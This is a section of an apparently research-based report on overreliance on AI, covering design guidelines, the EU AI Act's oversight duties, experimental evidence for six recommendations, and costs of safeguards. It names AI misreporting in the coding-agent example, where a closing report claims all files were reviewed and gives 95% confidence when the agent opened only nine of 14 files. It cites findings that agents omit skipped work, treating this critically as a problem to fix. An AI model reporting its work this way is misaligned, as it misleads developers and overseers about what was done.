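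The guidelines advise developers to calibrate confidence scores against known results, and to use a few broad levels if the data don't support finer ones. People will hardly distinguish 75% from 76%, but a score of 90% may change their decision. The guidelines also describe a confusion that Warren, Eser and colleagues later found in interviews. If a system is 80% confident in the caption "A group of people sitting around a table and having dinner", a blind user can't tell whether the doubt concerns the people, the table or the dinner.

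One suggested solution is to highlight the parts of the output that the AI is uncertain about. Later studies by Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues and by Villavicencio and colleagues found no benefit when the highlighting was based on token probabilities. Highlighting the parts that programmers were likely to edit worked better, so highlighting may be useful when it is based on a better signal.

Ibrahim and colleagues add advice specific to language models. Developers could stop rewarding unwarranted certainty in training. Designers could state a model's limits at the start, add an extra click at important decisions, and remove human-like cues such as typing indicators and text that appears word by word. Educators could replace benchmark scores with plain summaries, since few people know what 85% on the MMLU test means for them.

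The advice on human-like cues has some indirect support. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people delegated too much to a chatbot that had a name and typed out its answers, but they didn't test these features separately. Showing text word by word also lets people start reading sooner, so without it they would wait longer.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of this advice into legal duties, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) to supply instructions to the deployer (the organisation that uses it). The instructions must cover:

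- the system's intended purpose
- its expected accuracy, and the measure used
- known or foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy
- foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- where applicable, how to interpret its output

This is close to Microsoft's second guideline, except that the instructions go to an organisation, and the employee who reads the output may never see them.

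Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

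The requirement that users be made aware of automation bias is weak by comparison. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues found that labels warning of a chatbot's flattery lowered trust slightly but did not clearly reduce its influence. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and neglects design and context as causes of the bias. This criticism seems fair where, for example, an employer gives staff too little time to check the AI's output. But Article 14 also requires suitable interface tools, so a warning in a manual may not be enough to comply.

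A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent safety assessment. *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives toys and medical devices as examples of regulated products. A system can also be high-risk because it has a listed use in one of eight areas, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard names as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice.

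Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses in the eight areas | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

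Whether these rules cover ordinary chatbots and coding agents depends partly on how companies advertise them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the provider's examples promoted it. For example, a company that advertised its chatbot with a picture of a recruiter ranking job applicants couldn't rely on terms of service that excluded that use.

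The National Advertising Division similarly judged the overall message of Microsoft's claims for Copilot, not just the disclosures. The European Commission's draft isn't binding, but it gives companies a reason to make narrower claims. They may also add exclusions that few users will read.

A duty that applies more widely has, since 2 August 2026, required providers of certain systems to disclose that people are interacting with AI, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. This may stop people from mistaking a chatbot for a human, but it is unlikely to stop them from overestimating what it can do. A plain AI label had no detectable effect in the experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues.

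### Which recommendations the experiments support

The table compares six common recommendations with the experiments. "Support" means that a design helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, not just that it lowered their trust.

| Recommendation | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| State limits | Mixed | An accuracy gauge removed about 40% of users' overestimate (Kocielnik and colleagues, 2019). A disclaimer improved decisions on logic questions but not on jar estimates (Bo and colleagues, 2025), and ChatGPT's notice had no measurable effect on medical students (Kıyak and colleagues, 2026). |
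| Show confidence | Supported only for accurate signals | Players chose well when wording was perfectly reliable (Zhou and colleagues, 2024). Scores from a real model didn't improve accuracy (Villavicencio and colleagues, 2026). |
| Cite sources | Supported | Links led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). |
| Explain | Contradicted as a way to expose errors | One-sided explanations made people accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). Arguments on both sides looked better in a small trial (Palod and colleagues, 2026). |
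| Add friction | Mixed | Making people think first reduced overreliance but not total errors (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021). Questions about a plan's assumptions also reduced overreliance (Ghosh and colleagues, 2026). |
| Report failures | Not tested on users | Agents often leave out skipped work (Smyth and colleagues, 2026), but none of these experiments compared frank reports with ordinary ones. |

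Citing sources is the best-supported recommendation, but the links must be real and relevant, as they were in the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues.

Explanations can improve users' overall accuracy when a tool is usually right, but a designer who adds them to help users catch mistakes will probably make them catch fewer.

It is harder to judge whether stating a tool's limits works, because the experiments mostly tested general warnings. Microsoft's advice and the instructions that Article 13 requires are more specific. The review by Blanchard and colleagues suggests that specific descriptions may work better than the "mixed" verdict implies, if developers know where their models fail and users read the descriptions. Nushi and colleagues concede that most people don't read documentation.

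### A coding agent's completion message, redesigned

All six recommendations apply to a coding agent's closing report. In this invented example, a developer asks an agent to add discount codes to an online shop and to check all 14 files that handle payments. The agent adds the codes but opens only nine of the files. It writes three tests, which pass, but can't run an older test because it lacks a password. The first column shows a typical closing report and the second a revision.

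| Original line | Revised line | Basis for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "All done! Discount codes are fully implemented." | "Discount codes work at checkout in three tests. Refunds on discounted orders are untested." | Judgement. Users often complain of premature claims of success (Tang and colleagues), but this wording is untested. |
| "I reviewed all the payment code." | "Opened 9 of 14 payment files. Not opened: the five refund files." | Evidence for the problem (Smyth and colleagues), judgement for the remedy. |
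| "All tests pass." | "Three new tests, written by this agent, pass. One older test did not run because it needs a password." | Evidence that people are often confident in faulty code that passed visible checks (Dissanayake and colleagues), judgement for the remedy. |
| "The code is clean, secure and ready for release." | Deleted | Evidence from trivia questions that people rely on confident statements (Zhou and colleagues). |
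| "Confidence: 95%" | Deleted | Evidence that agents' estimates are far too high and barely separate good work from bad (Kaddour and colleagues). |
| Four paragraphs on how the code works | "Price calculation: 22 changed lines. Code entry form: 31 changed lines." Each item links to the code. | Evidence from factual questions that links help and one-sided explanations don't expose errors (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues). |
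| No mention of assumptions | "Assumption: customers can use one code per order. Is that right?" | Evidence from writing tasks (Ghosh and colleagues). |

The two deletions are the best supported, because the claims they remove give the user little information about whether the code is right. The evidence for the last two changes comes from other kinds of task. A link to a source lets a reader compare an answer with something independent, but a link to changed code only shows the user what she still has to inspect and understand.

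The counts of files and tests should come from the tool's own record of what the agent opened and ran. If the model writes them, they may be as unreliable as the sentence they replace. Even an accurate record doesn't show that the agent took account of what was in the files it opened.

Wang and colleagues argue that verification should suit the user and the task. Someone who can't read code would learn more from a preview of the checkout page with a discounted price than from a link to 22 lines of code. But a preview shows only one case, so it wouldn't reveal that a second discount code makes the price negative. Wang and colleagues also warn that producing tests by default creates work that many tasks don't justify. If an agent has only corrected a spelling mistake, "Changed one word in the help page" is a complete report.

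The tool could show the confidence score again after the kind of statistical correction that Kaddour and colleagues tested. The developer might then learn that about 35% of such changes succeed, but not whether this one did.

Nobody has tested the revised message as a whole, and it could backfire. A user who reads that five files remain unopened may conclude that the agent is honest and check the other nine less carefully. To test this, researchers could give developers the same finished tasks, some with planted defects, along with either the original or the revised message. They would measure how many defects the developers caught, how much correct work they redid, and how long they took. The last two measures matter because developers would also catch more defects if a message made them redo everything.

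### The case against heavy safeguards

Every safeguard takes time, including on tasks where nothing is wrong. Suppose a developer gives an agent 20 tasks a day and spends two extra minutes on each fuller report, 40 minutes in total. If one task in 20 is wrong and the extra attention catches half the errors, she catches one error every two days, which takes 80 minutes. If the agent improves until only one task in 100 is wrong, catching each error takes 400 minutes. That could still be worthwhile for a payment system but not for a personal website.

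Safeguards also make people reject right answers, and this happens more often as models improve. Suppose the rates that Buçinca and colleagues found held for an AI that was right 98% of the time. In every 100 decisions, making people think first would then add about 0.4 correct decisions where the AI was wrong and lose about five where it was right. That would be worthwhile only if following wrong advice did at least about 13 times as much harm as ignoring right advice. The rates might change with a better AI, but a safeguard that made sense in 2021 may now do more harm than good on the same task.

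Frequent warnings can also become useless, as they did for the developer who pressed "Enter" at every request for confirmation. Limiting confirmations to actions that users can't undo, such as deleting files, would reduce this problem. But designers would have to identify those actions correctly, and users might assume that anything without a warning was safe.

Preferences are another obstacle. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, whether or not the answers are right. Khadpe and colleagues found that modest descriptions also put people off trying a product. A company that describes its product cautiously may therefore lose customers to a rival that makes bolder claims. Rules that apply to every company would reduce this disadvantage, but the AI Act's high-risk duties won't cover most everyday uses.

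However, users don't always prefer confident answers. When Liu, Yona and colleagues prompted models to express uncertainty more accurately, people usually preferred the new answers. Microsoft warns that unrealistic expectations lead people to abandon products. Companies may therefore have a commercial reason to describe their products' limits accurately, at least where customers discover errors quickly. The incentive is weaker where errors stay hidden, as with insecure code.

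A more basic objection is that nobody knows how much harm overestimation causes. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to classify 1,339 incidents in a public database. The number involving overreliance on AI rose as AI spread, while their share of all incidents showed no lasting decline. But these reports can't show how often overreliance causes harm, because the database doesn't count the times people used AI without trouble. The researchers acknowledge that known harms from language models' errors are often isolated cases, and attribute this partly to poor measurement. This uncertainty is a good reason to collect better data and adopt simple safeguards, such as a count of unopened files, but a much weaker reason to make every user wait 30 seconds for every answer.
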